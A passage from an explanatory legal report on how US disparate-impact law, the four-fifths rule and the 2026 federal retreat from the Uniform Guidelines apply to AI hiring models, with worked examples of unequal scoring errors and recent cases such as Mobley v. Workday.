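Here *y* is job performance, *x* is the model's score, and *g* is 0 for one group and 1 for the other. If *b*₂ is not zero, the groups perform differently at a score of zero. If *b*₃ is not zero, a one-point increase in score predicts a different improvement in performance for each group.

Suppose that two groups of equal size perform equally well, averaging 56 out of 100. The model gives group A an average score of 60 and group B an average of 50, because it misreads group B's recordings. Within each group, the scores have a standard deviation of 10, and each extra point of score goes with 0.6 extra points of performance. A single line fitted to everyone is *y* = 29.6 + 0.48*x*, where *x* is the score and *y* is the predicted performance.

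| Score | Group A's average performance | Group B's average performance | Prediction from the single line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 56 | 53.6 |
| 60 | 56 | 62 | 58.4 |
| 70 | 62 | 68 | 63.2 |

The single line underpredicts group B by 2.4 to 4.8 points at every score in the table. In the equation, *b*₂ is 6 and *b*₃ is zero. If scores are normally distributed and the cutoff is 60, the employer selects 50 percent of group A and 16 percent of group B. The resulting impact ratio of 0.32 would prompt a validity study anyway. The regression then shows that the gap in scores comes from the model, not the applicants.

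The agencies recognized that many employers could not run such a study, because it needs a substantial number of people from each group in comparable jobs. Section 14B(8) places the duty mainly on large employers and test developers. An employer that cannot feasibly run the study may usually keep using a procedure that is otherwise valid.

### Errors that the regression test misses

The regression test is good at finding scores that are too low for one group, but less reliable at finding scores that are only noisier for one group. In the earlier example of two groups with equal true quality, the score error had a standard deviation of 0.5 in group A and 1.0 in group B, so an extra point of score predicts 0.8 points of quality in group A and 0.5 in group B. The test would detect these unequal slopes with a large enough sample.

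But a well-trained model may already allow for the noise by shrinking group B's scores toward the average. Each extra point of the adjusted score then predicts one extra point of quality in both groups, and the two regression lines coincide, so the model passes the test. At a cutoff of 1, it still selects 64 percent of group A's qualified applicants and only 33 percent of group B's. A study would reveal the problem if it reported the correlation between score and quality for each group, which is 0.89 for group A and 0.71 for group B.

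A regression test on only the people an employer hired can even get the direction of bias wrong. In the first example of unequal errors, group B's hires would do worse than group A's, so the test might suggest that the model was too generous to group B. The agencies warn in section 14B(8) that a fairness study can mislead when one group's range of scores is severely restricted, but the employer would still lack performance data on the applicants it rejected.

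### Why a model may never reach these tests

Under section 1B of the Guidelines, an employer need not conduct a validity study if its procedure has no adverse impact. Section 14B(8) likewise calls for a fairness study only when the procedure has an adverse impact on a significant group. The model that missed 22 of group B's 50 qualified applicants had an impact ratio of 0.90 and no significant gap in selection rates, so its employer would normally not have to conduct either study. The statute's three steps also begin with disparate impact.

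The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which considers the validation rules unlawful, argues in a footnote that section 1B exempts almost nobody, because virtually every employment practice has some adverse impact on some protected group. If so, the gap would be small, but the pymetrics data suggest otherwise. Bommasani and colleagues found an adverse impact on Black applicants at fewer than one in five of the positions they tested, even before correcting for the number of tests. Small differences in selection rates are very common, but most do not count as adverse impact under the agencies' standards.

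Employers have reasons to validate a hiring model even when it shows no adverse impact. A model that picks the wrong people costs them money, and a procedure without adverse impact this year may have it next year. Burrows, the former EEOC chair, cites return on investment as a reason to ensure that AI tools measure job-related skills. She also describes disparate-impact law as one of the few legal incentives to check that these tools work as advertised. Her example is a trucking company that rejected women based on a strength test. The company had no evidence that the test was related to the job, and many of the women had already done the work successfully.

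Employers have a legitimate business interest in accuracy, but a model's overall accuracy can hide large errors for a small group. In the earlier fusion example, text scores had the same error in both groups, while video scores were much noisier for group B. Suppose an employer could measure true quality perfectly. If group B made up a tenth of the study, the fused score would correlate at 0.87 with quality, against 0.86 for text alone, and the employer would keep the video. If the groups were equally large, the fused score would correlate at only 0.78, against 0.86 for text alone, and the video would appear to reduce accuracy. An employer with few people from group B could therefore validate carefully, report the result honestly and still miss the problem unless it looked at each group separately.

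### Less discriminatory alternatives

Even if the model is job related, the plaintiff can still point to a less discriminatory alternative. This idea comes from *Albemarle*, where the Court treated such an alternative as evidence that the employer's reasons were a pretext. Under Section 3B of the Guidelines, employers should also look for alternatives, including other ways of using the same procedure, as part of any validity study.

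A fused model offers more alternatives than a paper test does, and the easiest is to drop a modality. In the mock interviews that Booth and colleagues studied, the words-only model was almost as accurate as the one with all signals and had a higher average impact ratio. Using words alone would be a strong alternative if those results held for real applicants and job performance. They may not, since chance could explain much of the difference in ratios.

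In the same study, retraining without the features that revealed gender raised the ratio just as much but reduced accuracy far more. An employer could reasonably reject that version as less valid, but would find it harder to reject the words-only model. Changing the fusion method is another option, although both early and late fusion left a large gender gap in the experiments with penalized labels.

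Changing the weights on a model's inputs can work better than removing an input. The table below shows three versions of the model from the earlier example, where the video's error has a standard deviation of 0.8 in group A and 1.9 in group B. Each version uses the same weights for everyone. The last column gives the share of above-average applicants who pass a cutoff set at the average.

| Weights on text and video | Correlation with quality, A and B | Qualified applicants selected, A and B |
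|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.89 and 0.71 | 85% and 75% |
| 1.0 and 0 | 0.86 and 0.86 | 83% and 83% |
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.89 and 0.85 | 85% and 83% |

Moving weight from the video to the text barely hurts group A and removes most of the gap. But a plaintiff from group B could not use the third version as a less discriminatory alternative, because all three versions select half of each group and so none has less disparate impact than the others. If the employer raised the cutoff to 1, the original model's noisier scores for group B would put group A's selection rate below four-fifths of group B's, and the new weights would raise the impact ratio from 0.77 to about 0.94. Applicants from group A, rather than group B, could then demand the better model, even though the original model measures group A more accurately.

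Plaintiffs also disagree with the government about how good an alternative has to be. The Office of Legal Counsel maintains that an alternative must be equally effective, taking cost into account, and that the employer should win if the point is reasonably debatable. It relies partly on *Wards Cove*, but the 1991 amendments tied the concept of an alternative practice to the law as it stood on June 4, 1989, the day before that decision. This weakens the Office's argument, though a plurality of the Court had already mentioned cost in a 1988 case. Dropping a video or changing two weights costs little, so for these models the dispute would mostly be about accuracy.

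### Limits on repair

The most direct way to correct unequal errors is often illegal. Under 42 U.S.C. § 2000e-2(l), employers may not adjust scores, use different cutoffs or "otherwise alter the results of" employment tests on the basis of race, color, religion, sex or national origin. Congress was responding to race-norming, in which public employment offices reported applicants' test results as percentiles within their own racial group.

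In the regression example, adding 10 points to every score in group B would make one line fit everyone perfectly. If the groups are defined by race or sex, the employer can't legally make this adjustment, even with proof that the model scores group B 10 points too low. The ban would probably also cover a model that rescales features separately for men and women when it scores applicants. One of the models Booth and colleagues tested did this.

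Section 14B(8) allows an employer that finds unfairness to keep a procedure with "appropriate revisions in its use", so that people's chances of selection match their chances of success. In 1978 that could have meant a separate prediction line for each group. Since the 1991 ban, an employer has had to change the model for everyone. One option is to give less weight to any recording with poor sound or low transcription confidence, regardless of the applicant's group. This would help group B most if its recordings have these problems most often.

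*Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) limits when an employer can use a different remedy, discarding the results. In 2003 the city of New Haven gave written and oral exams to firefighters seeking promotion. White candidates passed the captain exam at a rate of 64 percent and Black candidates at 37.5 percent, an impact ratio of 0.59. The ratio on the lieutenant exam was 0.54. The city threw out both sets of results, and a group of white and Hispanic firefighters sued. The Supreme Court ruled for them five to four, holding that an employer that discards results because of race must have a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. The failing ratios were not enough, because the city would have been liable only if the exams were not job related or if it had refused an equally valid, less discriminatory alternative.

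The city's lawyers pointed to one alternative that closely resembles late fusion. The written exam counted for 60 percent of the score and the oral exam for 40, and changing the weights to 30 and 70 would have put more Black candidates in contention. The Court found no evidence that the new weights would be equally valid, and added that changing the formula could well have violated the ban on altering scores by race. An employer that wants to reweight a fused model should therefore do so before it scores the applicants, with evidence that the new weights predict performance at least as well.

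### Debiasing during training

Developers can also remove bias while they train a model. Peña and colleagues group the available methods by whether they change the data, the training or the finished output. Some methods that change the output set a separate threshold for each demographic group, which section 2000e-2(l) forbids for race and sex. The method Peña and colleagues propose penalizes, during training, features that reveal gender or ethnicity, but it scores every applicant with the same model. The law is much less clear on methods of this kind, and no court appears to have ruled on them.

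The argument for allowing it starts with the statute's wording. The ban concerns test scores and results, and a model in training has not yet tested anyone. Two applicants with identical files would get identical scores whatever their race or sex. Test writers have long tried out draft questions on different groups and dropped questions that disadvantage one group for no good reason. In *Ricci*, the Court said that employers may consider, before giving a test, how to design it to give everyone a fair opportunity regardless of race.

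The argument against a penalty in training is that the developer uses people's race or sex to change who gets selected. The penalty can change scores just as a later adjustment can, and the ban on adjusting scores would mean little if employers could do the same thing during training. The Office of Legal Counsel holds that even race-neutral actions are intentional discrimination when their purpose is to alter racial balance. On that view, a developer who tunes a model until its impact ratio reaches 0.8 risks liability even if the finished model never uses race as an input.

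Debiasing is easier to defend when it aims to reduce errors than when it gives up accuracy to reach a target ratio. For example, a vendor that collects more recordings of Black speakers because its recognizer mishears them is correcting a measurement, and any change in selection rates results from that correction. Retraining a model after seeing how a particular group of applicants scored, and then rescoring the same people, is harder to defend because it comes close to what New Haven did in Ricci v. DeStefano.

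### Disability and the "screen out" rule

The Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) bars employers from using tests or other criteria that "screen out or tend to screen out" a person with a disability, unless the criteria are job related and consistent with business necessity. The rule protects individuals as well as classes, so an applicant with a disability can challenge a single mis-scored interview without using an impact ratio to compare groups.

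Under the ADA, when an applicant's disability impairs her hearing, sight, movement or speech, the employer must choose and give tests so that the results reflect the ability being tested and not the impairment. Tests meant to measure the impaired skill itself are exempt. Title VII has no equivalent rule for race or sex. The ADA also requires reasonable accommodation, such as captions for a deaf applicant.

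A complaint against the software company Intuit and the interview vendor HireVue relies on all three rules. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) filed it with the Colorado Civil Rights Division and the EEOC on March 19, 2025. According to the ACLU's *Complaint of Discrimination* (2025), D.K. is a Deaf Pawnee woman who speaks with a deaf accent. She had worked for Intuit over five tax seasons, earned a bonus every year and led a team that supported about 400 tax associates. In 2024 her manager encouraged her to apply for promotion to seasonal manager, and Intuit asked her to complete a HireVue interview.

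D.K. asked for a human captioner. Intuit told her that the software had subtitles, but she couldn't find a way to turn them on and had to use her browser's automatic captions, which made more mistakes. Intuit rejected her in August. The next month she received an email with advice to give more concise and direct answers and to "practice active listening".

The complaint cites a 2024 study in which several speech recognizers got, on average, half the words wrong for deaf and hard-of-hearing speakers. D.K. had already experienced this kind of error at Intuit, which used software to check whether she followed her scripts on customer calls. The software reported that she was departing from them when she wasn't. Her supervisors said they could not make the measure more accurate, and moved her from phone calls to text chat.

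Both companies deny the allegations. HireVue's chief executive told HR Dive that Intuit "did not use a HireVue AI-based assessment", and Intuit said that it provides reasonable accommodations to all candidates. If HireVue is right and no model scored the interview, the claim about transcription errors fails, whatever the research shows about speech recognizers. The captioning claim would survive, because it concerns what D.K. could understand. The complaint's evidence of automated scoring in this interview is indirect, as D.K. inferred it from the feedback email's generic wording and return address.

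If a model did score the interview, Intuit might argue that the job required clear communication and that the interview tested it. How the accuracy rule applied would then depend on what the interview was supposed to measure. D.K. could answer that she had communicated well with customers and colleagues for years, mostly in writing or on captioned calls. A low score would therefore reflect the software more than how well she would do the job.

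No outcome has become public. HRExaminer's *What's Up with AI and HR Tech Litigation?* notes that outsiders can see little of the case because an administrative agency is handling it. Public Justice's *D.K. v. Intuit/Hirevue*, the case page of a legal group that also represents her, lists no decision. The Colorado agency finds "probable cause" when its investigator decides that discrimination probably occurred, but the headline of 5280's *Why Does This State Agency Almost Never Find Probable Cause* says this almost never happens in workplace cases. Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) reports that the EEOC has dismissed at least one disparate-impact charge under a September 2025 memorandum. That policy could affect D.K.'s race claim under Title VII, but her request for captions raises a different issue.

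Other disability claims have followed. In *Mobley v. Workday*, the court let a plaintiff keep an amended ADA claim that hiring algorithms can screen people out through signs of illness such as medical leave, according to Duane Morris' *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*. In October, the ACLU (2026) asked California's civil rights agency to investigate Criteria Corporation, which sells a test in which applicants match facial expressions to emotions. The ACLU argues that the test closely resembles clinical tests for autism. If it does, employers that use it may be breaking a separate ADA rule against medical examinations before a job offer.

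The ADA protects only people with disabilities, and an applicant first has to learn that software assessed her wrongly. D.K. asked for her personnel file in October 2024, and Intuit had shared only minimal documents by the time she filed her complaint. A hearing applicant whose regional accent causes errors in the same speech recognizer has no accuracy rule to rely on. To bring a disparate-impact claim under Title VII, she would have to start by comparing selection rates.

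## The legal force of the four-fifths rule and the Uniform Guidelines

An applicant who claims that a hiring model has a disparate impact by race or sex sues under Title VII. The statute contains neither a duty to audit nor the four-fifths rule, which comes from the Uniform Guidelines. In 2026 the federal government set out to withdraw the Guidelines and to narrow the disparate-impact theory behind them.

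### Four sources of authority

Title VII has the most legal force because no agency can repeal its disparate-impact provision. The Supreme Court could reinterpret the provision or strike it down, but for now an applicant can sue over a practice that "causes a disparate impact".

The EEOC acknowledges in its *Statement of Regulatory and Deregulatory Priorities* (2026) that Title VII lets it write binding regulations only on procedure, recordkeeping and reporting. The four-fifths rule and the Uniform Guidelines' standards for validity studies fall outside those subjects, so they are an interpretation of the statute that judges can follow or reject. The Supreme Court gave earlier EEOC testing guidelines "great deference" in *Griggs* and *Albemarle*. Judges have less reason to defer now, because the Court held in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024) that they must decide for themselves what a statute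 means.

Court decisions are the third source. *Griggs*, *Albemarle*, *Teal* and the Supreme Court's more recent case law bind lower courts whether or not the Guidelines exist. Judges also established the practice of measuring gaps in standard deviations, so a plaintiff could still prove a disparity if the four-fifths rule disappeared.

States and cities have their own discrimination laws, which federal agencies cannot rescind. The impact ratio in New York City's Local Law 144 rule is based on the Guidelines, but the rule includes its own formula, so auditors there would still calculate ratios if the Guidelines were rescinded.

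### What would remain of an audit duty

The Guidelines are the closest thing to a federal audit requirement. Section 15A calls for employers with more than 100 employees to keep selection figures for each job and check them for adverse impact at least once a year. Without the Guidelines, that annual check would disappear, along with the 0.8 threshold and the agencies' policy of not pursuing a single component when the overall result is fair.

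Employers could still be liable if the Guidelines were rescinded. An employer sued over its model would still have to prove that the model is job related, and one that had never compared its selection rates would learn of a disparity from the plaintiff's expert. Employers would then have reason to audit their models to protect themselves. National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026) notes that the Guidelines gave employers an accepted method for proving the defense, which is itself in the statute. It treats as an open question whether courts would still find the validation principles persuasive after a rescission. Courts probably would to some extent, since the principles draw on testing research and on cases such as *Albemarle* that remain good law.

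Losing applicant data would be a bigger problem. According to Seyfarth's *EEOC Identifies Broad Rulemaking Initiative* (2026), the Guidelines' recordkeeping rules and the EEO-1 report together give employers the legal basis to collect applicants' race and sex. An employer that stopped collecting this data could not calculate an impact ratio, and an applicant who sued would have to estimate one from names, addresses or a survey. The agencies would also lose the provision that lets them infer adverse impact from missing records.

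If the Uniform Guidelines lost their force, the legal basis for examining unequal accuracy would weaken even more than the basis for examining unequal selection. Section 14B(8), which calls for a study of whether scores are fair to each group, is the clearest federal request under Title VII for evidence about unequal accuracy. The testing profession's standards recommend similar studies, but employers don't have to follow those standards.

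### The Justice Department's argument

On June 9, 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, told the EEOC that its approach to disparate impact is unconstitutional. The Office reasons that because the constitutional guarantee of equal protection bars the government from discriminating by race, the government also can't pressure private employers into doing so.

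The Office's next premise is that nearly every job requirement affects one group more than another, so an employer liable for effects alone is always at risk, and its safest course is to make its workforce match the racial balance of the applicants. The Office's main example is *Ricci*, in which New Haven discarded its firefighters' exam results for fear of a disparate-impact suit.

Liability for effects alone would therefore be unconstitutional. But the Office does not conclude that section 2000e-2(k) is invalid, because lawyers try to read a statute in a way that avoids a constitutional conflict. It adopts a reading that Justice Scalia raised in his *Ricci* concurrence, in which disparate impact is an "evidentiary tool" for exposing intentional discrimination. It also relies on *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), in which the Supreme Court limited part of the Voting Rights Act to circumstances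 that strongly suggest intentional discrimination.

This reading changes each step of a disparate-impact case:

- The plaintiff must prove that the practice itself caused the gap, as opposed to outside factors or the employer's other practices.
- The employer then needs to show only that the practice is "rational, convenient, or helpful" for a valid business purpose. Selection procedures such as aptitude tests, SAT scores and high-school graduation requirements are presumptively job related.
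- The plaintiff can still win by proving that an alternative would cause less disparate impact and work equally well for the employer.

The logic is that an employer with a plausible reason for a practice, and no equally good alternative, probably did not adopt it to discriminate. A demanding business-necessity test would also hold such employers liable and push them back toward racial balancing.

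The Office argues from these premises that the validation rules require too much of employers. It counts 34 "essential" items of documentation for a criterion-related study, 19 for a content study and 25 for a construct study. It also objects that the Guidelines make the employer look for the component that caused a gap, a task the statute leaves to the plaintiff. It accepts that statistics can still help prove intentional discrimination.

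The argument depends mainly on the incentive premise, and the evidence for that premise is thin. New Haven is a real example, but it is only one city, and it lost its case. Congress has also banned some of the most direct forms of balancing, such as adjusting test scores by race. But pymetrics did tune its models to reduce group gaps before clients used them, using federal standards as the benchmark. That is a response to the threat of liability, although whether it amounts to racial discrimination is disputed.

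### The replies from the 1991 Act and *Griggs*

Former EEOC officials, including former chairs Burrows and Jenny Yang, published a rebuttal on July 1, 2026, which Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) summarizes. The officials argue that Title VII has never been limited to motive, since its 1964 text already covered practices that "deprive or tend to deprive" people of opportunities. They also point out that no other justice joined the Scalia concurrence, that *Callais* was about redistricting, and that the Justice Department offered no evidence that the established rules push employers into race-based decisions.

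The critics' best argument is the wording of the 1991 amendments. Under section 2000e-2(k), the employer must "demonstrate" that a practice is job related, and Title VII defines that word as meeting the burdens of production and persuasion. A presumption that tests are job related takes the burden off the employer. *Wards Cove* did something close to this, and Congress reversed it. Congress also stated that it meant to codify business necessity as the Supreme Court had explained it in *Griggs* and other cases before *Wards Cove*. The Office takes its looser standard largely from a 2015 housing case.

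*Griggs* is even harder to fit into the new reading. Duke Power's diploma requirement and aptitude tests are both listed as presumptively job-related practices, and its hope of a better workforce seems like a "helpful" business purpose. Part of the racial gap came from North Carolina's schools, an outside factor. Yet the Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the workers. The Office of Legal Counsel replies that the plant's segregated jobs and the timing of its tests showed a serious risk of intentional discrimination. That is historically plausible, but the Court's ruling did not depend on it.

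The National Women's Law Center's *OLC EEOC Opinion Explainer* (2026) says that an executive-branch opinion cannot change the law that Congress and the courts have made. An article in the Daily Journal, a legal newspaper, reads the 1991 Act as making disparate impact enough for liability, even without intent.

The critics have a much stronger reading of the statute, but the constitutional question is more open. In *Ricci* the Court expressly declined to decide whether its own compromise satisfied equal protection, and in the 2015 housing case it warned that liability based only on a statistical disparity would raise serious constitutional questions. But Title VII already lets employers justify a disparity, so it does not impose liability on statistics alone. The justices would have to go beyond their past rulings to adopt the Justice Department's whole argument.

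### A fused model with a ratio of 0.7

Suppose an employer's fused model advances 500 of 1,000 white applicants and 350 of 1,000 Black applicants. The impact ratio is 0.70 and *z* is about 6.8. The employer bought the model from a vendor, has no validity study, and says the score helps it find good communicators.

| Stage | Established reading | Justice Department's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Plaintiff's first showing | Met, if the court treats the fused score as one practice | Met only if she also rules out causes outside the model |
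| Employer's defense | It must prove the score is job related, and has little to offer | A plausible link between communication and the job is probably enough |
| Alternative | Needed only if the defense succeeds | She must prove that another model works equally well |
| Likely winner | Applicant | Employer |

Which side the missing study hurts depends on how the law is read. On the established reading, it hurts the employer, which has to persuade the judge without data linking scores to performance. The employer could commission a study during the lawsuit, as the paper mill did in *Albemarle*, but the court would view it with the same suspicion. A court can accept evidence other than a formal study, but a vendor's assurances would be a poor substitute.

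On the Justice Department's reading, the lack of a study mostly hurts the applicant. To win at the last stage, she might propose a model that scores only the text, but she would have to show that it predicts performance as well as the fused model does, and nobody has measured the fused model's predictive accuracy. If the comparison is reasonably debatable, the Office would side with the employer, so an employer would be better off not knowing whether its model works.

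Proof of score errors would help her more under the stricter causation rule. The employer could blame an outside factor if Black applicants scored lower because of unequal schooling, but if they scored lower because the speech recognizer transcribed their words incorrectly, the model itself created the gap. An expert could test this by correcting the transcripts by hand and rescoring the applicants. The employer could still defend the score as helpful, but that defense is weaker for the part of the gap caused by transcription errors, because those errors don't measure communication.

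Neither reading helps much when selection rates are nearly equal, because the claim would normally fail at the first stage no matter how unequal the errors were.

The legal position differs when noisier scores raise one group's selection rate, as in the earlier example, where the better-measured group's rate fell below four-fifths of the other group's. The Office holds that disparate-impact law protects majority groups equally, and relies on the Supreme Court's 2025 decision in *Ames*, a disparate-treatment case. White or male applicants could therefore use such a ratio, subject to the same strict limits.

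### From the executive order to the rescission

The federal retreat began with Executive Order 14281, which President Trump issued in April 2025. The order aims to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible", as quoted in Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026). An executive order can direct federal agencies but cannot amend Title VII. The EEOC stopped pursuing disparate-impact claims, according to the National Law Review, and on June 4, 2026 it adopted an enforcement plan that prioritizes intentional discrimination. The Justice Department issued its opinion five days later.

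Lawyers disagree about which agencies the opinion binds. Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* says it binds only the EEOC, which requested it, while National Law Review's *DOJ Reinterprets Title VII Disparate Impact* (2026) says it binds all federal agencies. Executive branch agencies customarily treat these opinions as authoritative, and at least one other agency has acted on this one. Under either reading, courts can reject it.

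The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) sets rules for hiring federal civil servants. Its interim final rule removed references to the Uniform Guidelines from the federal personnel regulations and took effect on July 31, 2026, according to the law firm NT Lakis. OPM kept the requirements that federal hiring methods be job related and based on sound job analysis, and allowed 60 days for comments. The change doesn't apply to private employers, and the EEOC's own copy of the Guidelines is still in force for them.

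The EEOC has split its rescission into two rulemakings. The timetable below comes from its July 2026 agenda, as National Law Review reports it.

| | Interpretive guidelines | Recordkeeping requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda number | 3046-AB43 | 3046-AB45 |
| Main subject | How to assess and validate a selection procedure | Selection records by race, sex and ethnicity, and validation documents |
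| Stage in July 2026 | Final rule | Proposed rule |
| Planned date | Final in November 2026, effective January 2027 | Proposal in July 2026 |
| Public comment | None offered | Required |

Seyfarth found no explanation in the agenda for treating the interpretive and recordkeeping parts differently. The likely reason is that federal law generally exempts interpretive rules from public comment, while removing a binding recordkeeping duty requires the full process. If the interpretive part is removed first, employers will temporarily have to keep figures on selection by race and sex with no federal threshold for judging them.

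The White House was reviewing the proposed rescission in October 2026. As of early December, news outlets had not reported a final rule, so the November target appears to have slipped. According to the EEOC's agenda entry, rescinding the interpretive part would not affect how other agencies, such as the Departments of Justice and Labor, interpret and apply the Guidelines. Given the June opinion, however, the Justice Department is unlikely to enforce them.

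### Why private and state enforcement continues

The Justice Department overstated employers' protection when it announced the opinion, saying that businesses can use aptitude tests and similar tools "without fear of violating Title VII" simply because outcomes differ. Individuals can still sue under Title VII once they have filed a charge with the EEOC and received notice of their right to sue, even if the agency has dropped the charge. A judge would then apply the statute and Supreme Court precedent. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* reports that lawyers and labor economists are warning employers not to stop monitoring their tests.

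The loss of federal enforcement still matters a great deal because the EEOC can investigate at no cost to the applicant and can demand an employer's records before any lawsuit. A rejected applicant usually knows only her own result, so without an investigator she may never learn that a model scored her or what its impact ratio was. Employers can also repeat the Justice Department's arguments in court, and Crowell & Moring expects them to.

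State agencies can fill part of the gap. In August 2026 SHRM reported that New York and New Jersey had recently expanded disparate-impact liability and that Illinois and Maryland had written it into statute. California, Colorado, Massachusetts and Minnesota also recognize it. An employer that uses one model nationwide will in practice have to satisfy the strictest of these states' laws.

### State rules that bear on testing

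Since October 2025, regulations from California's Civil Rights Council have explicitly applied the state's employment discrimination law to automated decision systems. Bias testing is optional under these regulations, but whether an employer tested, how recent and thorough the testing was, and how the employer responded to the results are all relevant to a claim or defense. Employers must keep data from these systems for four years. The council also warns that a system analyzing tone of voice or facial expression may discriminate by race, national origin, sex or disability, a warning directly relevant to hiring models that analyze video.

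New Jersey's Division on Civil Rights adopted detailed disparate-impact rules in December 2025 that cover automated hiring tools. An employer there can be liable for the effects of a tool it bought, so it has good reason to ask the vendor for results by group before using the tool.

Since January 2026, the Illinois Human Rights Act has barred employers from using AI in hiring in ways that have a discriminatory effect and required them to tell applicants that they use it. An older Illinois law on video interviews comes closer to requiring an audit. Employers that rely solely on AI analysis of a video to decide who gets an in-person interview must report to the state the race and ethnicity of applicants who do and do not advance. An employer using a fused model may escape this duty by arguing that it does not rely solely on the video, because the model also scores the CV.

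Colorado has been the least settled of the four. As passed in 2024, its AI act required employers to use reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination and to assess high-risk systems every year. In 2025 the legislature postponed the act's effective date to June 30, 2026. Disparate-impact claims under the state's older discrimination law do not depend on the act.

These laws generally concern discriminatory effects, and none of the four states makes an impact ratio below 0.8 illegal in itself or clearly requires an employer to compare error rates between groups. California's approach leaves the most room for evidence about error rates, since an employer that tested only selection rates could face questions about how thorough its testing was.

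### *Mobley v. Workday*

In the leading private case, Derek Mobley is suing a vendor, Workday. Mobley, who is Black, is over 40 and has a disability, alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and that its screening software helped to reject him. Workday objected that it was not his prospective employer. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin rejected the theory that Workday was an employment agency, but allowed the case to continue on the theory that it was the employers' agent, because Title VII's definition of an employer includes its agents. According to the complaint, employers had handed over to Workday's software a traditional part of hiring, the decision to advance or reject an applicant.

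The agent theory matters for fused models because the vendor usually holds the component scores, the training data and the results from other clients. A plaintiff who can sue the vendor can request them directly. The theory is weaker if the vendor supplies a score that recruiters are free to ignore. A lawyer quoted by SHRM expects most plaintiffs to sue the employer that made the decision. *Mobley* does not relieve employers of liability.

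In May 2025, the judge conditionally certified an age collective covering applicants aged 40 and over whom Workday's system had allegedly declined to recommend since September 2020. Applicants must opt in, and Workday can ask the court to decertify the collective after the two sides exchange evidence.

The next major ruling came on June 22, 2026, two weeks after the Justice Department opinion. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that Judge Lin refused to dismiss claims under California law, even for applicants outside the state seeking jobs elsewhere, because Workday allegedly took part in the unlawful conduct from its California headquarters. If other courts agree, California's rules could apply to hiring in other states whenever the vendor is based in California. Lin also kept the disability claim about proxies such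 as employment gaps. She dismissed a claim of discrimination against Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had not followed the procedure for adding it, so she did not decide whether the software disadvantages them.

Workday denies the allegations. It says its tools assess only qualifications and do not make hiring decisions, and that it tests them to confirm they do not harm protected groups. No court has yet decided whether the software has a disparate impact.

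The Justice Department opinion has little effect on Mobley's age claims. In a footnote, the Office of Legal Counsel leaves the Age Discrimination in Employment Act out of its analysis because courts don't treat age classifications with the same constitutional suspicion as racial ones. Age claims face other obstacles, though. The employer can defend a practice by showing that it rests on a reasonable factor other than age, which is easier than proving business necessity. Federal appeals courts in Chicago and Atlanta have also held that outside job applicants can't bring disparate-impact claims under the age law, but their decisions don't bind the court in California.

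### A pending case on measuring group effects

A Supreme Court case about selective school programs in Montgomery County, Maryland, could affect how courts measure a policy's effect on a group, because it raises the question of what to compare the group's results with. The case concerns alleged intentional discrimination by a public school system, so it will not decide what Title VII requires of private employers.

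An earlier dispute over a Virginia high school shows the difference. After the school changed its admissions policy, the Asian American share of offers fell from about 73 to 54 percent. The appeals court that also covers Maryland found no disparate impact, because Asian American students made up only about 49 percent of applicants and so still received offers at an above-average rate. When the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2024, Justice Alito dissented, objecting that the appeals court had ignored the loss caused by the change.

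Employers that reweight a fused model could face the same dispute. Suppose the original weights select 60 percent of group A and 42 percent of group B, an impact ratio of 0.70, and new weights select 52 and 50 percent, a ratio of 0.96. Group A still has the higher rate, so the four-fifths rule shows no harm to it, but its selection rate has fallen by eight percentage points. If the Court favors the before-and-after comparison, applicants from group A could more easily argue that the new weights harmed them, though they would still have to show that the employer changed the weights because of race.
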